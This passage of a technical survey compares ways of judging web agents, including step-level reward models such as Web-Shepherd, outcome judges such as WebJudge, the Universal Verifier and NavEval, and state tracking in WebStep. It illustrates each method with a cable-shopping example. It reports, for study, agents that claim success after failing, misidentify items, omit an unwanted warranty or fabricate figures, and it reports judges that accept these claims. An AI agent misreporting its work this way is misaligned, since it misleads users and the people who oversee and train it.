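### Adding a screenshot often made judgments worse

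Kim and colleagues compared evaluators given the tree alone with evaluators given the tree and a screenshot on 776 single steps, 707 from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. At each step, the evaluator scored five possible actions, one from a human demonstration and four that were wrong. Its accuracy is the share of steps where the demonstrated action got the highest score, so random guessing would give 20%. All the models in this table also received a reference checklist of subgoals. Each cell gives the accuracy with text alone, then with text and image.

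| Evaluator | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new sites | Mind2Web, new domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.1 → 33.8 | 42.6 → 41.2 | 40.8 → 39.3 | 39.1 → 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 → 39.4 | 52.0 → 50.0 | 51.3 → 43.2 | 53.6 → 37.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 → 28.2 | 40.5 → 27.7 | 32.9 → 25.9 | 30.4 → 24.6 |
| Web-Shepherd (3B) | 80.3 → 76.8 | 79.7 → 79.1 | 79.1 → 74.1 | 85.5 → 87.0 |

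The image lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The only gain was one more correct step out of 69, for Web-Shepherd on WebArena. On the same steps, GPT-4o fell from 37 correct to 26.

The image also helped in some cases outside this table. When GPT-4o-mini had to write its own checklist, the image improved its accuracy in three of the four groups, including a rise from 30.4% to 37.7% on WebArena. But Web-Shepherd's accuracy with its own checklists fell from 89.9% to 75.4% on WebArena when the image was added. GPT-4o got every step right in more tasks with the image in one group, Mind2Web's new sites, where the share rose from 5.1% to 15.4%.

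Kim and colleagues suggest that input from several modalities can introduce ambiguity and act as noise. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and the setup probably favours text. A candidate action such as `click [34]` refers to an element by number, which appears in the tree but not in a plain screenshot. To use the screenshot, the model has to look up the element in the tree and then find it in the image. The correct clicks were also on numbered elements, so the benchmark provides little evidence about drawn graphics, where a screenshot should help most.

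Web-Shepherd's text version started from Qwen2.5-3B and its image version from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so the model changed along with the input. The results from prompted judges are better evidence because the model stayed the same when the input changed. None of the comparisons tested screenshots alone, so they can't show that an accessibility tree is better than a screenshot.

These models are also old now. In WebStep, a 2026 benchmark, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 82.7% of the tasks using only screenshots, while a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that also received a list of interactive elements succeeded on 85.3%. The 2.6-point difference doesn't measure the value of the list, because the agents used different models and were acting rather than judging. But the screenshot-only result makes it hard to argue that current models need a tree to understand a page. A team building an evaluator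 today would do better to run its own comparison than to rely on the 2025 figures.

### Tracking states instead of reading pages

A developer who builds the website can avoid much of this. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduced WebStep, which consists of ten self-hosted sites and 1,800 tasks. Each site has a formal model of what the user can do there and what each action changes. The researchers call this approach semantic state tracking.

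They write a state as $s = (s^p, s^i)$. The first part, $s^p$, is the agent's position in the interface, including the address, the search and filter settings and any open window. The second part, $s^i$, is the set of facts about items that the site has revealed so far, such as a product's price or seller. There is a fixed list of meaningful actions, and a transition function $T$ gives the next state:

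$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

When the agent clicks on something, the page doesn't update itself. It passes the action to the model, which computes the new state, and the site then redraws the page from that state. The record of states is therefore exact for everything relevant to the task. For the cable task, it might look like this:

```
Search("usb-c cable")
Filter(colour = black)
Sort(price, ascending)
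OpenProduct(8841)                reveals: length = 2 m
AddToCart(8841, quantity = 1)
```

The Add to Cart button doesn't need a name here, because the record comes from the model rather than the page.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a state. The team first recorded ordinary tasks on real websites, capturing only screenshots and user actions. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, turned these recordings into a specification of the items, pages, actions and rules, and then into a working site. People reviewed and corrected the output at each stage. Automated tests checked that clicks in the browser changed the state as expected, and also replayed a correct solution to every task.

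Each task has exactly one correct item, and many have decoys that look the same in a list and differ only on their own pages. In the cable task, a decoy might be a black cable at the same price whose product page gives its length as 1.8 m. Because the record includes which pages the agent opened, Chung and colleagues could assess separately whether the agent found the right item and whether it then completed the task.

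| Agent | Success | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| OpenAI agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude agent (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The three small agents have similar success rates but different weaknesses. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl, but GUI-Owl was better at completing the task afterwards. More decoys widened the gap between strong and weak agents. Claude found the right item in 98.7% of runs with one decoy and 89.8% of runs with three, while Qwen's rate fell from 78.2% to 51.4%.

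Comparing the states of different attempts can also locate where one went wrong. Chung and colleagues took successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the last state they had in common. When the attempts diverged after that state, the failed one had most often opened the wrong item's page. A process reward needs this kind of information, and the comparison provides it without a judge, although the study used it only to compare agents.

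The success rates include runs in which the agent reached the right item and had enough information but never took the final action. The researchers counted these runs because some agents, Fara in particular, consistently stopped just before that action. Only 29.4% of Fara's runs ended with the required final action, below its reported success rate of 35.7%. Counting the incomplete runs is reasonable for studying how agents search, but in the cable task it would count an empty cart as a success.

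The record shows that a fact was on the page, but the agent may not have taken it in. It also shows the agent's actions but not their purpose, and it omits half-finished searches because the model registers a search only when the agent submits it. WebStep's sites also lack late-loading content, personal recommendations and third-party services, all of which make live pages hard to judge.

This method doesn't transfer directly to a live shop, where the real state is on the shop's server. A developer could write a program that maps each page to a state such as "one cable in cart", but the program would have to read the tree, the HTML or a screenshot, so it would have all the gaps described above. However good its model is, an evaluator can verify only changes that appear in the page or its backend.

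### Sites that declare their actions

Website owners could close part of this gap by describing their sites' actions in a form that software can use. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, would let a page offer an agent named functions, each with a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. A shop might offer `add_to_cart` with a product number and a quantity, and the agent would call the function instead of looking for a button.

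An evaluator can interpret a call to `add_to_cart` with product 8841 and quantity 1 much more easily than a click on an unlabeled box. But the call records only what the agent asked for. To verify the result, the evaluator also needs an accurate reply from the shop stating what is now in the cart. A dishonest site could return false information, just as it can put text on a page to mislead the evaluator.

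Declarations also depend on developers writing them correctly and keeping them up to date, and the history of ARIA is not encouraging. WebAIM found an average of 57 errors on home pages that used ARIA and 27 on those that didn't. Pages that use ARIA tend to be more complex, so it may not have caused the extra errors. But 35% of the menus built with ARIA created barriers because they lacked the markup or interactions that such menus require. A shop could declare `add_to_cart` just as carelessly, for instance by returning "success" before checking whether the cable is in stock.

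## Judging whether a finished task succeeded

One attempt at the cable task ends with the right cable and an unwanted warranty in the cart. The agent might report only that the cable is there. An outcome evaluator can then recognise the failure only if it reads the cart page and gives it more weight than the agent's report.

### Judges that read screenshots

The judge by Pan and colleagues reads the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final page. It can find the warranty if the agent stopped on the cart page, but not if the agent went back to the home page first.

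In *WebVoyager* (2024), He, Yao and colleagues gave their judge the agent's final answer and up to the last 30 screenshots by default, but not the list of actions. The screenshots here would include the cart page, so the judge could find the warranty, but it would have to notice one line in one image while also reading a confident report of success. When run on GPT-4V, this judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other.

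Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, the judge for Online-Mind2Web, to deal with two weaknesses of that design: agents sometimes report things that didn't happen, and a model that reads every screenshot at once can lose track of the important one. WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A model extracts key points from the task. For the cable these might be black, USB-C, at least 2 m, cheapest, in the cart, and nothing else in the cart.
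2. It rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those above a threshold, up to a maximum of five.
3. It decides on success from the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, without the final answer.

WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge in the same test. WebJudge doesn't see the agent's final answer, so false reports in that answer can't mislead it, but some other failures become hard to detect. For example, an agent that finds the information a user asked for but never passes it on has failed, even though the screenshots alone look like a success. WebJudge is also limited to five screenshots for the whole task, so if the task is to add a cable to a cart, several good screenshots of the cable could leave no room for the cart page.

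### The Universal Verifier on the cable task

The Universal Verifier, by Rosset and colleagues, chooses screenshots separately for each criterion. Starting from the rubric, here the three criteria from the earlier scoring example, a model rates each screenshot against every criterion. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the result for the warranty attempt might be:

| Screenshot | Colour and length | Cheapest | One unit in cart |
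|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Home page | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Search results | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Black filter on | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4. Sorted by price | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 5. Product page | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 6. "Added to cart" message | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 7. Cart page | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The verifier keeps the best few screenshots for each criterion, for instance five. Once a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier can drop earlier ones that score below 5. For the cart criterion, this leaves only screenshots 6 and 7. If two screenshots tie, the verifier ranks the later one higher because it is more likely to show the current state. The model then describes what each chosen screenshot shows about its criteria.

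The model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone. The agent searched, filtered, sorted, opened the right product and clicked Add to Cart, so it gets 10 out of 10. The second time, the model also uses the screenshots, which override the agent's claims wherever the two conflict. The agent still meets the three criteria, but the side-effect pass finds the warranty and lowers the process score. In the last scoring step, the model judges the outcome a failure.

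Rosset and colleagues score twice, with and without the screenshots, because a model that has them may use them to find support for a claim that the agent never established. In one example where the difference was small, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

The verifier penalises three kinds of unsupported claim. In the cable task, a contradiction would be reporting $7.49 when the page shows $8.99, and a fabrication would be promising free returns that no page mentions. An omission would be declaring a cable the cheapest after checking only some of the results. The original example of an omission is an agent that named the top team in a hockey conference after looking at one of its two divisions. An agent may still draw conclusions from missing information, such as reporting that online booking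 is unavailable when no page offers it.

Judging an attempt this way takes many model calls. An attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls. Of these, 47 rated one screenshot each and can run in parallel on a cheaper model. Counted the same way, the seven-screenshot attempt above would need up to 20 calls. Developers can add more calls by repeating the final scoring steps several times, then taking the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

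### Error rates and Cohen's kappa

To test an evaluator, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the evaluator passes. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attempts that it fails:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

Here $FP$ and $FN$ count the false positives and false negatives, while $TP$ and $TN$ count the successes and failures that the evaluator judged correctly. Some studies instead report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate.

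Plain agreement is easy to misread when one verdict is much more common than the other. If an agent fails 90% of its tasks, a program that always returns "failure" agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement we'd expect by chance if the person and the evaluator each kept their usual share of "success" verdicts but assigned them independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

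As an example, take WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o, which Rosset and colleagues tested on 140 attempts. Their published rates imply about 81 real successes and 59 real failures, divided roughly like this:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Person: success | 62 | 19 |
| Person: failure | 27 | 32 |

The judge and the human labels agree on 94 of the 140 attempts, so $p_o = 0.67$. The judge passes 89 attempts and the people passed 81, which gives

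$$p_e = \frac{89 \times 81 + 51 \times 59}{140^2} = 0.52$$

and a kappa of 0.31. So an agreement of 67% is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect. Precision, the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, is 62 out of 89, or 70%. It depends on how often the agent succeeds, so the same judge would have lower precision on a weaker agent even if its two error rates stayed the same.

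### AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench was the first large test of judges for web agents. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks from five benchmarks, by agents running on four models. Six experts labelled each attempt for success, for actions that could cause unwanted side effects, and for repetitive loops. Where two experts labelled the same attempts, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

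The team tested 12 judges. Two were versions of Pan and colleagues' design. One came from NNetNav, a method for generating training data, whose judge reads a summary of how the pages changed and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The other nine used the team's own simpler design, which answers all three of the experts' questions in a single call, using the agent's steps and either the final accessibility tree or the final screenshot.

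| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, final tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simple judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' design, final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav's judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one marked as successful were failures. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better.

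The benchmarks' programs missed 44% of the successes, for instance when exact match rejected a full sentence that contained the right answer. The programs also passed some failed attempts, an error that the WebArena-Lite audit couldn't measure. On WebArena, their precision was 79.0%, meaning that about one in five attempts they passed had failed according to the experts.

These errors change which agent looks better. The table gives success rates on WebArena.

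| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. The programs and the judge both ranked Qwen higher, although the programs underestimate every agent and the judge overestimates every agent. The judge reversed the experts' ranking because it overestimated Qwen by more, about 19 points compared with about 8 for GPT-4o.

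Lù and colleagues also varied what the judge saw of the final page, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The screenshot alone gave the highest precision (64.5%), and the tree alone gave the highest recall (86.1%). Providing both gave a precision of 62.1%, lower than the screenshot alone, in line with what Kim and colleagues found for single steps. With neither, the judge had only the agent's actions and reasoning, and its precision was still 60.7%. Seeing the page therefore added less than four points of precision, so much of the verdict must have come from the agent's own account.

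The team's examples of errors fit this. One agent was asked to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim. In a third case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase.

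The same judges were very poor at detecting side effects. Whatever input GPT-4o mini was given, experts found a side effect in only about 7% of the attempts it flagged. It could easily flag the warranty, but it would also flag so many attempts without side effects that the warning would be useless.

Precision also varied a lot between benchmarks. The best judge reached 94.6% on WorkArena, where agents fill in forms and lists in ServiceNow, but 63.0% on WorkArena++, which uses the same software for longer tasks with several parts. A clear interface evidently doesn't help much if the judge loses track of what the task required. Precision was also 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where success often depends on what a picture shows.

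### CUAVerifierBench

To test the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues made a benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, from two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. In-house experts labelled the internal set, which has 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks. Two annotators hired through Browserbase labelled each attempt in the Browserbase set, which has 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. Each cell below lists the number for the internal set first, then the number for the Browserbase set.

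| Evaluator | Model | FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.58 |

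On the internal set, the Universal Verifier almost never marked a failed attempt as a success. This is a big improvement on the other two, but the result overstates its accuracy. The first author developed the verifier over 32 experiments, checking each version against these same 140 attempts, so the internal set measures how well the design fits data it was tuned on. The set also has only about 59 failures, and even no false positives among 59 would be compatible with a true false positive rate of around 5%.

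On the Browserbase set, the false positive rate was 0.08, but Fara-7B succeeded on only about 17 of the 106 tasks, according to the labels used in the table. With so few successes, even a few false positives make up a large share of the passes. The published rates imply a precision of about 60%, compared with almost 99% on the internal set.

The verifier also misses about a third of the successes on both sets, which leaves less data to train on. Some of these misses come from strictness about details. Early versions failed attempts for minor faults, such as stating without proof that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The first author added a rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. A coding agent that later continued the tuning added another useful rule, which requires the model to name a specific critical problem before it returns failure in the outcome step if the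 process score is 95% or higher. Kappa varied by chance from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts, so small differences between versions are weak evidence that one is better.

Replacing the judge can roughly halve an agent's reported success rate. Fara-7B succeeded on 74.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, but on 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably between the two, because WebVoyager's judge passes many failed attempts and the Universal Verifier rejects many successful ones.

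### What a stronger model changes

The comparison above isn't quite fair, because WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge originally ran on older models. Rosset and colleagues reran both on GPT-5.2, changing nothing else. On the internal set, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge became so strict that it marked more than half of the successes as failures, and its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

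The Universal Verifier's advantage comes partly from its design and partly from the model it runs on, though Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the design alone. When they ran it on older models, it still beat the other judges on the same model, with a kappa of 0.53 on GPT-4o (against 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge) and 0.59 on o4-mini (against 0.44 for WebJudge). But its false positive rate on GPT-4o was 0.36, and it needed both the design and a strict model to bring that rate close to zero.

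Using a newer model does not always make the verifier stricter. With GPT-5.1, the verifier passed 17% of failed tasks and rejected 15% of successful ones. With GPT-5.2, it passed no failed tasks but rejected 28% of successful ones. With GPT-5.4, the rates were about 7% and 21%. Kappa was 0.68 with both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a developer who compared only kappas would have no reason to prefer either of those two models, although they would produce very different training data.

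Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, found the same trade outside the web. They had investment bankers judge 2,464 rubric criteria for 24 banking tasks, in which agents produced spreadsheets, slides and documents. They then counted over-acceptance, where an evaluator credits a criterion that the agent hasn't met, and over-rejection, where it denies credit for one that the agent has met. These correspond to false positives and false negatives here. (Their own tables use the terms the other way round, because they treat "unmet" as the positive verdict.)

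The evaluator, Gandalf, is itself an agent that opens the files and decides what to check. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly accepted about 115 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 111 of the 1,633 met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it wrongly accepted about 22 and wrongly rejected about 266. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.864 and 0.849, a difference within the margin of error.

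Dücker and colleagues also tested evaluators on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and creating calendar events, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the kind of evidence used. Archipelago, which grades a text snapshot of what changed in the files, had an error rate of 21.8% and wrongly rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that agents had met. AutoRubric, which reads the log of the agent's tool calls and their results, had an error rate of 7.6%, and Gandalf had one of 5.3%. A call that sends a message has a defined meaning and a recorded result, so an evaluator can get most of what it needs from the log. AutoRubric lost its advantage over Archipelago on the banking tasks, where the quality of a finished slide matters. The personal-assistant results support the case for websites that declare their actions.

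### Reading the browser's network requests

On the web, the closest thing to a log of tool calls is the browser's network requests, which one of WebArena Verified's programs inspects. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, built a judge called NavEval that reads them. (This is a different team from the one that audited failure verdicts on five benchmarks.) For the cable task, the requests might include:

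```
GET  /search?q=usb-c+cable&colour=black&sort=price_asc
POST /cart/add   sku=8841  quantity=1  warranty=2y
```

The first line shows that the agent applied the colour filter and sorted by price, which can be hard to tell from a screenshot. The second includes the warranty. Raw traffic is full of advertising and tracking requests, so a program first keeps only requests that match the task's website, then removes random or irrelevant fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges success from the remaining requests, the task, the actions and the final screenshot.

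On the team's own benchmark, NavEval matched human judgments 91.2% of the time on average. Using the same Claude model, WebJudge matched them 81.0% of the time and WebVoyager's judge 77.1%, so the requests probably help. On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval reached 97.0%, ten points above the best version of WebJudge, but WebJudge ran on other models there. Switching WebJudge from o4-mini to Claude had raised its score by six points on the first benchmark, so some of the ten-point gap may come from the model.

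All these figures are raw agreement, with no kappa reported, and agents fail most of the tasks. SeeAct succeeded on only 9.2% of the plain navigation tasks, so a program that always returned "failure" would agree with people 90.8% of the time. NavEval's agreement for SeeAct was 92.2%. If that figure comes from the same tasks, kappa would be about 0.58. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded more often, the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.82, which is very good.

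NavEval can still miss relevant information. It uses only the last screenshot, so it may not see a length given only on the product page. The request filter compares subdomains, so it might discard the cart request if the shop handles its cart at a different address. Even if the filter keeps the request, the server may have refused it.

### Disputed labels

Every error rate in this section depends on human labels, which are less reliable than they appear. For the Browserbase set, annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their judgments. The table's results for that set use the final labels.

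Against the annotators' first labels, the verifier had a kappa of 0.39 and a false negative rate of 0.62. The published rates imply that the annotators first counted about 29 successes and later only 17. Of the successes in each count, the verifier had passed the same 11. Annotators changed 34 individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier.

Rosset and colleagues interpret this as people learning about errors they had missed, and some cases support that interpretation. One annotator had marked an attempt to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions as successful because the agent had set all the right filters. The verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. But people also tend to defer to a detailed explanation, and the study had no control group that saw a wrong verdict with an equally confident explanation. The claim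 that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other also depends on the labels annotators gave after seeing its verdicts. Before seeing them, the annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other, well above the verifier's 0.39.

AgentRewardBench's labels are open to dispute too, since Rosset and colleagues' expert rejected 8 of the 30 successes mentioned earlier. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the share of disputed successes is wide, from about 14% to 44%, and only one person relabelled them.

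Some of the disagreement seems to be error. In one task, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and it opened one with a phone screenshot. Other cases could depend on how success is defined. Lù and colleagues label side effects separately from success, so an agent that buys the right product along with several others can be marked "yes" for both success and side effects. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an unrequested purchase almost always makes the outcome a failure. If the user in the cable task had left out "and nothing else", the warranty attempt could therefore count as a success in one dataset and a failure in the other.

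Standards also differ on whether an agent should complete a purchase. In AgentRewardBench, an agent that put cereal in the cart failed because the user had asked it to buy the cereal. For a task to find a face wash and "buy it on Amazon", the Universal Verifier's rubric required the agent to stop just before the final purchase because it had no explicit permission to spend money.

An evaluator that followed Rosset and colleagues' definition perfectly would reject all 8 disputed attempts. Its false negative rate would be 27% against AgentRewardBench's labels, which count all 30 of those attempts as successes.

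## Scoring each step with written reasons

An evaluator that scores each action before the agent takes it could identify the click that adds the warranty in the cable task in time to stop it. A verdict on the finished task comes too late to do that and doesn't identify the click. Scoring each step is more valuable on long tasks, where a single outcome reward of 0 can count against dozens of good steps. When Kim and colleagues had people demonstrate web tasks, easy ones took a median of about 5 steps, medium ones 9 and hard ones 20, and some took more than 40.

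Outcome rewards can also credit useless steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of a long desktop task but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the goal. Training on the outcome alone would make those 59 steps more likely too.

A step evaluator runs at every step, often on several candidate actions, so cost matters. Kim and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o to search through possible actions on WebArena's 812 tasks would cost about $14,000. Web-Shepherd, the small reward model they trained instead, costs $4.67 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for GPT-4o.

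### Web-Shepherd's training data

The annotators wrote and demonstrated tasks on 50 websites from Mind2Web's training set. Reviewers discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks. GPT-4o then wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction and the demonstration. The items are deliberately coarse. For the cable task, choosing a colour and choosing a length would both come under "filter the results", so an agent gets the same credit for doing them in either order. Most tasks have three to five items.

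The human demonstrations contained actions but no reasons, whereas web agents usually write a reason before they act. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B therefore wrote a reason for each action, using the page before the action and a screenshot taken after it.

The team also needed wrong actions for comparison. At each step they had several models propose actions, then kept up to five that differed from the human's. But a different action isn't necessarily wrong, since clicking on a search box before typing is as good as typing straight into it. The team therefore wrote rules for deciding which alternatives to count as rejected:

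- If the person scrolled, went to an address or sent the user a message, any other type of action counts as wrong. GPT-4o also checks the content of alternative messages.
- If the person dragged something, anything except dragging, scrolling or hovering counts as wrong.
- If the person clicked on an element, a click on a different element counts as wrong unless it has an equivalent effect.
- If one action clicks on a field and the other types into the same field, the alternative doesn't count as wrong.

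These rules still mislabel some good actions. Suppose the person scrolled down to find the shop's colour filter, while a model proposed typing "black USB-C cable 2 m" into the search box. The first rule rejects the search, though searching may be better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't guarantee correct labels.

The result was 9,473 chosen actions and 30,960 rejected ones. Each rejected action is paired with the chosen action at the same step, which makes about 31,000 preference pairs. The headline figure of 40,000 pairs seems to be the sum of the chosen and rejected actions. The reward model worked better when the team trained it with more rejected actions for each chosen one. With four, an agent guided by the model succeeded on 32.1% of WebArena-Lite's tasks. With only one, the agent succeeded on 24.9%, barely above the 23.6% it reached without guidance.

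### Turning written feedback into a number

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist from the instruction and the address of the starting page. For each proposed action, it then reads the checklist, the history, the current page and the agent's stated reason. It writes a paragraph of feedback and labels every checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

It learns to do this by predicting the next token, the same way language models learn to write. If $y$ is the feedback followed by the labels, $C$ the checklist, $o$ the page and $a$ the action, training minimises

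$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, o, a)$$

Because the feedback comes first, the model can use it when choosing the labels. The two text versions started from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, and training took only about 16 GPU-hours.

To get a score, the software reads the probability that the model assigns to each label, rather than just the label it prints. "In Progress" counts half as much as "Yes". The published formula mixes up its indices, but the method it describes is an average over the $L$ checklist items and over $N$ sampled responses, normally five:

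$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_{n,l}(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_{n,l}(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

Suppose the agent in the cable task has filtered the results to black cables and proposes sorting them by price. One response might give these invented probabilities:

| Checklist item | P(Yes) | P(In Progress) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find black USB-C cables | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 |
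| Identify the cheapest one of at least 2 m | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Put one in the cart | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Confirm that the cart contains nothing else | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.050 |

The action's score is

$$\frac{0.925 + 0.600 + 0.125 + 0.050}{4} = 0.425$$

Now suppose the agent could instead open the first cable in the list without sorting. If this changes only the second item, to a "Yes" probability of 0.10 and an "In Progress" probability of 0.50, that item's score falls to 0.35 and the total to about 0.36, which is lower than the total for sorting. But the most likely labels are the same for both actions ("Yes", "In Progress", "No", "No"), so a score based on labels alone would be 0.375 for both.

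This may explain why probabilities helped so much on WebRewardBench, the 776-step test behind the earlier screenshot comparison. The 8B model chose the right action 67.4% of the time using the labels from a single response. Using the probabilities raised this to 79.2%, and averaging them over five responses raised it to 86.1%.

### Getting every step right

The steps in WebRewardBench come from 220 tasks, so Kim and colleagues could also count the tasks in which a model chose the right action at every step. All the evaluators in this table read only the accessibility tree.

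| Evaluator | Checklist | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new sites | Mind2Web, new domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 7.5% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reference | 7.5% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Web-Shepherd (3B) | Reference | 55.0% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | Reference | 57.5% | 51.3% | 61.2% | 85.0% |
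| Web-Shepherd (8B) | Its own | 50.0% | 38.5% | 43.8% | 80.0% |

Web-Shepherd is far more accurate than the prompted judges, but the best-looking result, 85% accuracy on WebArena, comes from only 69 steps in about 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, 85% means 17 correct, and the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

Checklist quality also matters. On Mind2Web's new domains, the 8B model got every step right in 61.2% of tasks with the reference checklist but in only 43.8% with its own. A checklist also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on single WebArena steps from 37.7% to 53.6%, although the number of tasks in which it got every step right did not rise.

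Kim and colleagues also trained versions of Web-Shepherd without the checklist or without the written feedback, and accuracy dropped substantially in both cases. They then compared their method with Bradley-Terry training, the usual way to train a reward model on preferences. A Bradley-Terry model outputs a bare number $r$ for each action and no text. The probability that the chosen action $a^+$ beats the rejected action $a^-$ depends on the difference between their numbers:

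$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a^+) - r(a^-))}}$$

A difference of 2, for example, means a probability of 0.88. Training raises this probability for each pair. With the same data and the 3B model, this method was less accurate than Web-Shepherd's, especially on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data. The team attributes the lower accuracy to the Bradley-Terry model's failure to make good use of the checklist.

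All these accuracies are hard to interpret because, in both the training set and the benchmark, a language model wrote the reasons for the correct actions after the fact. The models that proposed the rejected actions presumably wrote their reasons before acting. A reward model could therefore learn to recognise how the reasons for correct actions are written, rather than which action is better. The team didn't test for this.

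### Letting the score choose the action

A live test avoids that problem because the same agent proposes all the candidates. At every step, the team sampled 20 actions from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, kept the five most frequent, and executed the one with the highest score. The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite.

| Evaluator that chose the action | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
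|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd (3B) | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 34.55% | 39.39% |

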